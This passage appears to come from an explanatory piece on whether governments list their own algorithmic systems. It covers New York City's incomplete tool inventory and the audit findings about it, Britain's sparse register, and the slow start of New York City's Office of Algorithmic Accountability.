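### Do governments list their own systems?

A public register could at least tell welfare claimants, or their lawyers, that a score exists, but only if agencies fill it in.

New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year. The March 2026 list was the longest so far, according to a city spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). But three years after first telling the city to improve, the state comptroller found that it still had no complete inventory, because it relies on agencies to report their own tools. The comptroller also found that some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary and that it had no formal process for complaints from the public. A similar audit of New York State's own agencies found too little central guidance and oversight, according to Government Technology.

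Britain's register was also incomplete. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024, but it held only 33 entries in January 2025, according to a parliamentary committee. The number of entries doesn't reliably show how much software a government uses or whether its use is growing. To find out what is missing, someone has to compare the register with contracts and budgets, or inspect the agencies.

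New York City has passed laws to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which could do some of this. The office is supposed to examine agencies' tools, assess their risks and handle complaints. It was due to open by June 2026. By September the city had budgeted for six staff but announced nothing further about the office's work.
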